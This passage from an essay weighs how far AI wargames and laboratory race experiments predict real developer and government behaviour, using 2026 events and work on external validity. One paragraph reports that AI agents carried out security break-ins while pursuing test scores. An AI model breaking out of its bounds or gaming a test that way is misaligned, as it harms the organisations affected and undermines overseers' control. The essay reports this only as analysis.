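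Most of what followed was a reaction, though. In a letter of 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called the models' behaviour "a warning shot" (New York State Assembly, 2026). They evidently did not think their own laws were enough, because they asked the companies to pace development together and said such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

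Gruetzemacher and colleagues had described a similar pattern in some games, where governments took strong action on safety early and then turned to other goals. The facilitators thought it might take an accident to make governments focus on safety again.

The federal government was less willing to act. Condon reports that President Trump said in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay there. American government teams in the exercises often behaved similarly, but his statement may also reflect one president's views.

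Britain has proposed a 2027 agreement on human control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office says that Andy Burnham will use Britain's G20 presidency to seek this "Manchester Compact", which would cover oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The aim is to act before AI can improve itself without human direction. The compact is only a proposal, and several models could be released before negotiations finish.

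Even if governments moved as slowly in 2025 and 2026 as they do in Intelligence Rising, that adds little to the game's credibility. Its designers wrote slow governments into the rules, and many people who had never played it would have made the same prediction.

### National blocs and China

In the games, American companies usually sided with the US government, and the two Chinese teams planned together. Some statements by American companies fit this pattern. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that authoritarian governments might build "AI models that are more powerful than those built by the US" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

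But Anthropic has also had a dispute with its own government. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the terms Anthropic had rejected.

The same quarrel had already arisen in the games, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues list tension over autonomous weapons among their recurring patterns. Company players sometimes refused to build the weapons for the government, but in quite a few games they agreed in return for resources or favourable policy. The games were therefore better at predicting what the two sides would argue about than at predicting that they would form a united bloc.

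The exercises also left out an important group, the AI companies' employees, who can quit, leak information or embarrass their managers. Intelligence Rising has no team for them. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist the Pentagon's pressure.

Condon reports that Xi Jinping and Trump agreed in September to share information on AI's dangers and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. At least one Chinese developer has also given up some capability. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data. According to The Next Web, this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33 percent. Moonshot then released the model with open weights.

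Both facts fit the games' suggestion that China might take safety at least as seriously as the American government does. One summit and one model are too little evidence to confirm it, and they don't show how closely Chinese companies work with their government. It would have been more informative if Chinese developers had withheld a finished model for safety reasons, or if Beijing had rejected Trump's offer.

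### Theft of model secrets

Theft, usually through hacking or bribed employees, was among the most common events in Intelligence Rising. The nearest public counterpart is Anthropic's complaint about "industrial-scale distillation operations". Distillation means training one model on another's answers, so a company can copy some of a rival's abilities by asking the rival's model a very large number of questions.

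This could have the effect that players expected, since a developer that is behind can catch up without repeating the leader's research. But it doesn't require a break-in, so tighter security at a data centre would not prevent it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the complaint. A lack of public cases of ordinary espionage is weak evidence that it isn't happening, because a successful thief would try to keep the theft secret.

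AI agents, not rival companies or states, carried out the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026. Of the three kinds of exercise, only the AI Futures Project's has players for the AI systems, so its design looks more realistic on this point. However, the real agents were pursuing test scores rather than their own survival.

### Agreements and attacks

AI developers have made requests and proposals but no agreement to slow down, so nobody can yet say whether they would break one.

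On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,324 signatures within days. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces the text. The signatories write that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and ask the American government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement. OpenAI also endorsed the idea, saying that the world might need to control the pace at some point.

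The letter is useful testimony because the people who wrote it are taking part in the race. But people who wanted the government to solve the problem for them would write the same thing, so the letter doesn't show how strong the pressure is.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September and won support from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He does not support a general pause.

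Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable, since an established company can afford expensive tests more easily than a new competitor can. But it does not explain why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company gave up a product without hindering any competitor.

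These calls for a slowdown came while companies were still releasing models. In October, OpenAI said in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it would publish concrete proposals for pacing "soon". So far this resembles the middle of a game of Intelligence Rising, when companies talk to everyone about safety but no treaty exists. Unlike the players, real negotiators don't have to finish before a session ends.

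If the leading companies had signed a pact with outside inspections by the end of 2026, that would have counted against the finding that agreements are hard to reach, and a year of inspections that found no violations would then have counted against the finding that somebody usually cheats. The understanding between Trump and Xi may become a small test of the finding about cheating, if either government checks whether the other is sharing what it knows.

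No government is publicly known to have attacked a leading AI developer to stop it from winning the race. This is weak evidence that such attacks are unlikely, because players usually attacked near the end of a game, when a rival was about to deploy radically transformative AI, and those conditions have not arisen. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that Chinese teams were more likely to attack when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. If that is right, OpenAI's pauses may have made an attack slightly less likely as well as reducing the chance of an accident.

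### How exercises can change what they predict

AI wargames could influence the behaviour they try to forecast, because their players include some of the people whose behaviour the games are about. At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games had players with expert knowledge of AI, and AI companies arranged four of them. RAND's players include officials who might one day attend a real meeting of the kind the game simulates.

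Some designers also want to influence their players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say Intelligence Rising is meant both to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. They report that running the games also changed their own views. The three facilitators became significantly more worried about the consequences of a race, especially a war started because of fears about AI, and more willing to accept China "winning", particularly if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states.

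An exercise can therefore make its own prediction fail. A minister who has watched last-minute talks collapse in a game may open a channel to Beijing years earlier. If the real talks then succeed, the game's prediction will look wrong even though the game helped them succeed.

A wargame can also make its prediction come true. Suppose a company gains 10 points by pausing if its rival also pauses, loses 20 if the rival carries on, and gets zero if it doesn't pause. The company should pause if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A game full of broken treaties might lower the company's estimate from 75 to 60 percent. The company would then keep racing, although nothing about the rival had changed.

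This works only if the company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. In that case, a more pessimistic view of the rival would not change a one-time decision. OpenAI's pauses suggest that this description is too simple, since a company can have good reasons to stop even when its competitor has not.

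AI companies have begun to run exercises of their own. Senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been rehearsing how the public and Washington might turn against them after a disaster, according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a 'catastrophic' event insiders call inevitable* (2026), which summarizes an Axios report, Curi's *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026). The disaster they consider most likely is a cyberattack that disables something like banking or the internet. Wilkins's *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (2026), published by Futurism in October 2026, also draws on the Axios report.

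These exercises are closer to RAND's "Day After" format than to a simulated race, since participants start with the catastrophe and work out how people would respond. They show that executives take such an event seriously enough to prepare for it, but not that wargames caused the pauses of 2026, which OpenAI attributes to specific failures of its own security.

It is also unclear how the rehearsals will affect executives' decisions. After an afternoon of facing angry senators in a rehearsal, an executive may decide to delay the next risky model, or may come away with a better public relations plan and release the model on time.

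## Whether this evidence is independent of history, and how much it should count

People who reject comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons can still accept evidence from games and experiments. The historical argument is that the superpowers raced to build bombs and AI is like the bomb, so governments will race to build AI. The experimental argument relies on similar incentives instead. People took risks when moving faster than a rival could win them a prize, and AI developers can also win a prize by moving faster, so some of them will probably take risks too. This argument doesn't depend on the technology, and Fernández Domingos and Han's instructions to players didn't mention AI.

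This is a good reason to run such studies, but they replace one comparison with another, because a player's situation still has to resemble a developer's in the ways that affect behavior.

### When a comparison supports a conclusion

The philosopher Francesco Guala illustrates this kind of inference with a medical example in *Experimental Localism and External Validity* (2003). If people and laboratory animals have the same disease, and a toxin causes it in the animals, then the toxin probably causes it in people. The equivalent argument about AI would be that companies and players both skip safety work, and players do so because their rivals did, so companies probably do it for the same reason.

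Any two things are alike in countless ways, so Guala argues that a likeness is good evidence only if it would be improbable without a shared cause. Players and companies might both skip safety work, for example, but for different reasons, with players doing it because they are bored and companies because they can't find enough qualified staff. Researchers have to rule out such explanations before the likeness counts for much.

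Researchers also need to specify the situation they want to apply the results to, because nobody can say whether laboratory races apply to "the real world" in general. For example, they could ask whether one company would shorten its tests if a named rival released an equally good model first. They could then list the differences between that company and the players, and check which ones matter.

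Guala illustrates this with preference reversal, in which people choose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. The reversals mostly disappeared when people chose repeatedly and other traders could exploit their inconsistency. That result applies to markets with both features, but not to housing, where many people trade only once or twice. Similarly, experiments in which people learn to overbid less over many rounds are better evidence about ordinary AI releases than about a race to a decisive system, which may happen only once.

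Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, objects to starting with an experiment and asking how far its result extends, because this encourages poor reasoning about the situation being studied. Someone who started with a particular company would collect evidence about its contracts, staff and past releases, and might find that the experiment added little.

### How history gets back in

The games' rules incorporate some of the history that sceptics reject. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that it took roughly a century of car regulation before death rates began to bottom out, and that social media went unregulated for more than a decade. With these cases in mind, they designed Intelligence Rising so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. Anyone who thinks older technologies are a poor guide to AI has the same reason to doubt the game's portrayal of governments as slow.

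The designers also use history to judge which outcomes are plausible. Players often resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite the East India Company's dominance in the 1700s as a precedent. Players draw on their knowledge of history too, as when some saw Russia in SIGNAL's unlabelled map.

Laboratory races have less of this problem, because pressing one of two buttons to earn points doesn't remind people of much in particular. Participants still bring habits from sport, work and shopping, but someone who doubts the nuclear analogy has no special reason to object to those.

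Researchers also need past cases to find out whether their methods work. Guala describes a 1986 experiment by John Kagel and Dan Levin that reproduced an alleged market failure in auctions for oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico. The experiment was convincing because the laboratory auction used the same rules as the real one, imitated the uncertainty about what a lease was worth, and included professional executives. Kagel and Levin also had real auctions to compare their results with, whereas researchers who simulate races to radically transformative AI have no record of earlier ones.

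However, checking a method against history is different from treating history as a precedent. Green tested role-play on a steel company's investment decision. To learn something from the result, readers only have to assume that a method that predicts people's decisions in other conflicts will also work in conflicts about AI, not that a steel plant resembles AI.

Whether that is reasonable depends on why someone rejects the historical cases. If it is because AI is software, has many uses and comes from private companies, experiments largely avoid the objection. If it is because leaders will behave differently when they believe humanity's survival is at stake, experiments are no better than history, since no participant has faced such a decision either. We would also learn little from experiments about a race in which AI systems made the important choices.

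### The extrapolator's circle

Suppose an experiment shows that falling behind makes players afraid of losing, and that this fear makes them cut safety work. To apply the result to a company, we might check that falling behind frightens its leaders and that frightened leaders cut safety work. But then we would know the answer from the company alone and wouldn't need the experiment. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the "extrapolator's circle".

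Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains Steel's solution, comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the laboratory. They then compare the laboratory and the target only at a late step that every route to the effect must pass through. Steel's example is aflatoxin B1, a mould toxin that causes cancer in several animal species. Steel argues that scientists could find out whether it also causes liver cancer in people by comparing the late stages of how animals and people process the toxin, without tracing the whole process in people.

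Competitive pressure can reduce an AI company's safety testing only by changing the staff, computing power or time the company gives to that testing. An investigator could therefore check whether these resources shrink after a rival's release, without examining what happens in the boardroom.

Khosrowi accepts that this approach can help to explain past events. For example, some people exposed to aflatoxin had developed liver cancer, and the question was whether the cause was the toxin or hepatitis B, which was common in the same populations. Prediction is harder. A programme that gives away mosquito nets may reduce malaria in one region, but people in a second region might use the nets for fishing. If nobody in the second region has ever received a net, statistics from there can't show what people would do with one.

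Ordinary competition between AI developers is more like the aflatoxin case. OpenAI did not monitor all its tool-using models before July 2026, and an investigator could ask whether the reason was competition, cost or a misjudgment of the risk. A race to a decisive system is more like the mosquito nets, because neither the race nor its effects have happened yet.

Even detailed knowledge of a company may not be enough. Adapting an equation from Khosrowi, suppose that falling one place behind changes the share of safety tests a company skips by

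b + gW

percentage points, where W is how much reputation the company has at stake, b is the effect when W is zero, and g is how much each unit of reputation changes that effect. Anonymous players have no reputation to lose, so their experiment measures only b. If b is 10 and g is −4, a company with a W of 1 skips 6 points more of its tests when it falls behind, but one with a W of 3 skips 2 points fewer. Measuring the company's reputation wouldn't tell us this, because the experiment gives no information about g.

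Researchers can often test parts of a mechanism before they can test all of it. For insecticide-treated bed nets, Khosrowi suggests testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking local people how they would use the nets. For AI, Baumann and colleagues have shown that news about competitors changes firms' investment plans, though not the plans of leading AI developers. Former employees could say whether rivals' releases shortened their deadlines, and company records could show whether shorter deadlines reduced testing.

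People may misjudge or misreport what they would do, so Khosrowi recommends using several sources and asking people about others' behaviour as well as their own. The AI employees' letter of July 2026 could be one such source.

Governments could also make the real situation more like the laboratory. Guala describes how economists designed and tested auctions for mobile phone licences at the California Institute of Technology before anyone used them. Researchers could similarly test an inspection scheme on paid participants, and governments could then adopt the same rules for reporting and penalties. Experiments on agreements could therefore be more useful than experiments on unregulated races, because governments can choose the rules of an agreement.

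### Why repeating a game adds little

Suppose we want to know whether competing AI developers would leave safety work until late, and every game by one design team shows players doing so. Let r be the chance that the rules or the choice of players produce this pattern whatever real developers are like. The games change the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the pattern if the claim is true) / (chance of the pattern if the claim is false)

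The top of the fraction can't be more than 1 and the bottom can't be less than r, so the games can multiply the odds by at most 1/r, however many games give the same result. If r is one half, even odds can rise to at most two to one, or 67 percent.

A few games are enough to get close to this limit. Suppose players always delay safety work if the claim is true. If it is false, they delay it in half of the games, unless the design forces them to delay every time. If the chance that the design forces this, r, is one half, one game multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.33, five games by 1.94 and forty games by almost 2. Another forty games by the same team would add almost nothing.

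A separate team with its own rules and players would add much more. If its chance of forcing the pattern is also one half and is independent of the first team's, the chance that both force it is one quarter, so the limit rises from 2 to 4. One game by the new team would raise the multiplier from 2 to 2.67, more than another forty games by the first team could.

| Chance that each design forces the pattern | Highest probability with one team | Highest probability with two independent teams |
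|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 55% |
| 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 20% | 83% | 96% |

These figures start from even odds and are only illustrations, because nobody has measured r for any AI game. The value of r also differs between findings from the same game. In Intelligence Rising, r is close to 1 for the finding that governments are slow, and lower for the finding that safety work comes late, which the rules don't require.

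Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, gives the calculation a more formal basis. If a source is either reliable or consistently biased, a second report from it adds nothing to the first, but a report from an independent source adds evidence. Claveau was replying to the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, who assumed that an unreliable source gives random answers. Under that assumption repetition can help, because a random source would eventually give conflicting answers. Forty games that show the same pattern are therefore good evidence that the pattern isn't due to chance, but not that the design is unbiased.

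Design teams are rarely fully independent, since they read the same forecasts and recruit from the same circles. Suppose each of two teams has a 50 percent chance of forcing the pattern, but the second does so 80 percent of the time when the first does. Finding the pattern in both games can then multiply the odds of a hypothesis by at most 2.5, compared with 4 for independent teams. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ask for games by other teams, which would ideally come from other countries and professions too.

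Rubel describes a military organisation that made a related mistake. It gave more weight to results that came up in many wargames, but those results were largely the comments of senior experts who attended one game after another. Their opinions seemed to gain support each time the experts repeated them.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that more agreement can reduce confidence if there is a small chance that the whole process is faulty. This matters for the finding that no team in Intelligence Rising delayed deployment. Suppose real developers would refuse to delay either 80 percent or 40 percent of the time, and both rates seem equally likely at first. Suppose there is also a 5 percent chance that the game makes every team refuse to delay.

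| Refusals in a row | Chance that the 80% figure is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 20 | 55% |
| 40 | 50% |

The first few refusals are good evidence. But if teams refused only 80 percent of the time, forty refusals in a row would be so unlikely that the best explanation would be a faulty game, which provides no evidence about developers. The same run would not be suspicious if real developers would refuse every time. A few exceptions would have made the finding more convincing to anyone who doubts that developers behave so uniformly.

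### Agreement between games and experiments

Players competed hard in both Intelligence Rising and the laboratory races. This agreement should count as some evidence because the two methods have different weaknesses. The laboratory experiments had no facilitator to push the story towards a race, and most of their participants were not AI professionals who expected one.

But both designs include a prize for winning. If the prize is what makes people race, the two methods test the same assumption.

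Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a prize produces racing in every design that has one, whatever real developers are like. If it doesn't, each design still has a separate 30 percent chance of producing racing for some other reason, such as a biased facilitator. Racing in one design can then multiply the odds that real developers would race by at most about 2, and racing in two designs by at most about 2.8. Adding more designs with a prize could never raise the multiplier above about 3.3. If the two designs were each as prone to bias but shared no source of it, their limit would be about 3.8.

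Other evidence suggests that the prize matters but isn't the whole explanation. RAND's exercises had no winner, and their players disagreed about whether to race. In the experiment by Duffy and colleagues, however, people overspent even though they shared the prize. The experiment still rewarded competition, because people could gain a larger share by spending more.

Together, the games and experiments support the claim that many people compete hard when winning is worth much more than coming second. They don't test whether AI offers such a prize. Evidence on that has to come from the industry, such as how quickly rivals copy a new ability and whether customers stay with the company that had it first. Researchers can collect this evidence without comparing AI to the atomic bomb. They could also run Intelligence Rising without victory conditions, or divide the prize in the laboratory race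 according to progress, and see how much players still race.

Laboratory experiments and wargames differ on how often rivals reach agreements. Rivals in laboratory contests often made peace once they could talk, while few games of Intelligence Rising produced a deal to slow down. This might be because rivals were easier to check on in the laboratory. The prize can't explain the difference, because both the contests and the game had one.

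### What each kind of evidence can support

| Kind of evidence | Something can happen | A factor makes it more likely | How likely it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercises on AI | Good, if players weren't steered | Weak | Very weak |
| Experimental wargames | Good | Good for the factor that researchers vary, but untested on AI races | Very weak |
| Laboratory contests and races | Limited, because players choose from a short menu | Good for incentives that researchers vary | Very weak |
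| Games between language models | Useful for suggesting moves that experts can judge | Good for models, weak for people | Very weak for people |
| Role-plays of pending decisions | Good | Weak, unless researchers vary something | Potentially useful, once researchers have scored many forecasts |

A single game can be enough to support a claim that something is possible. Rubel describes a Japanese wargame before the Battle of Midway in which someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet while it was attacking the island. The planners seem to have ignored the question, and American carriers then carried out such an ambush. The question was worth taking seriously whether or not the game showed that an ambush was likely.

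For a claim about the direction of an effect, the important risk is that the experiment's design produces the difference between two conditions. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, for example, only winners could suffer a setback, which gave followers an extra reason to choose Unsafe. Random assignment alone would not remove that bias.

How often a result occurs in wargames is poor evidence of how probable it is, even when many games agree. Rubel describes two wargames in which several ships of the same type sink. In one, umpires carefully assess the ships' defences, while in the other they sink ships on purpose to see how officers report the losses. The combined number of sinkings would be a poor measure of how vulnerable the ships are. Rubel recommends combining insights from different games about a problem without giving weight to how often each result occurs.

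The calculation with r can't supply a probability by itself either, because it only changes someone's starting odds. If games double the odds, a person who began at 20 percent ends at 33 percent, and a person who began at 80 percent ends at 89 percent. Those starting odds usually come from how companies and governments have behaved before. Someone who rejects nuclear history as a guide can use the recent conduct of AI developers instead, but that is also history, though much more relevant.
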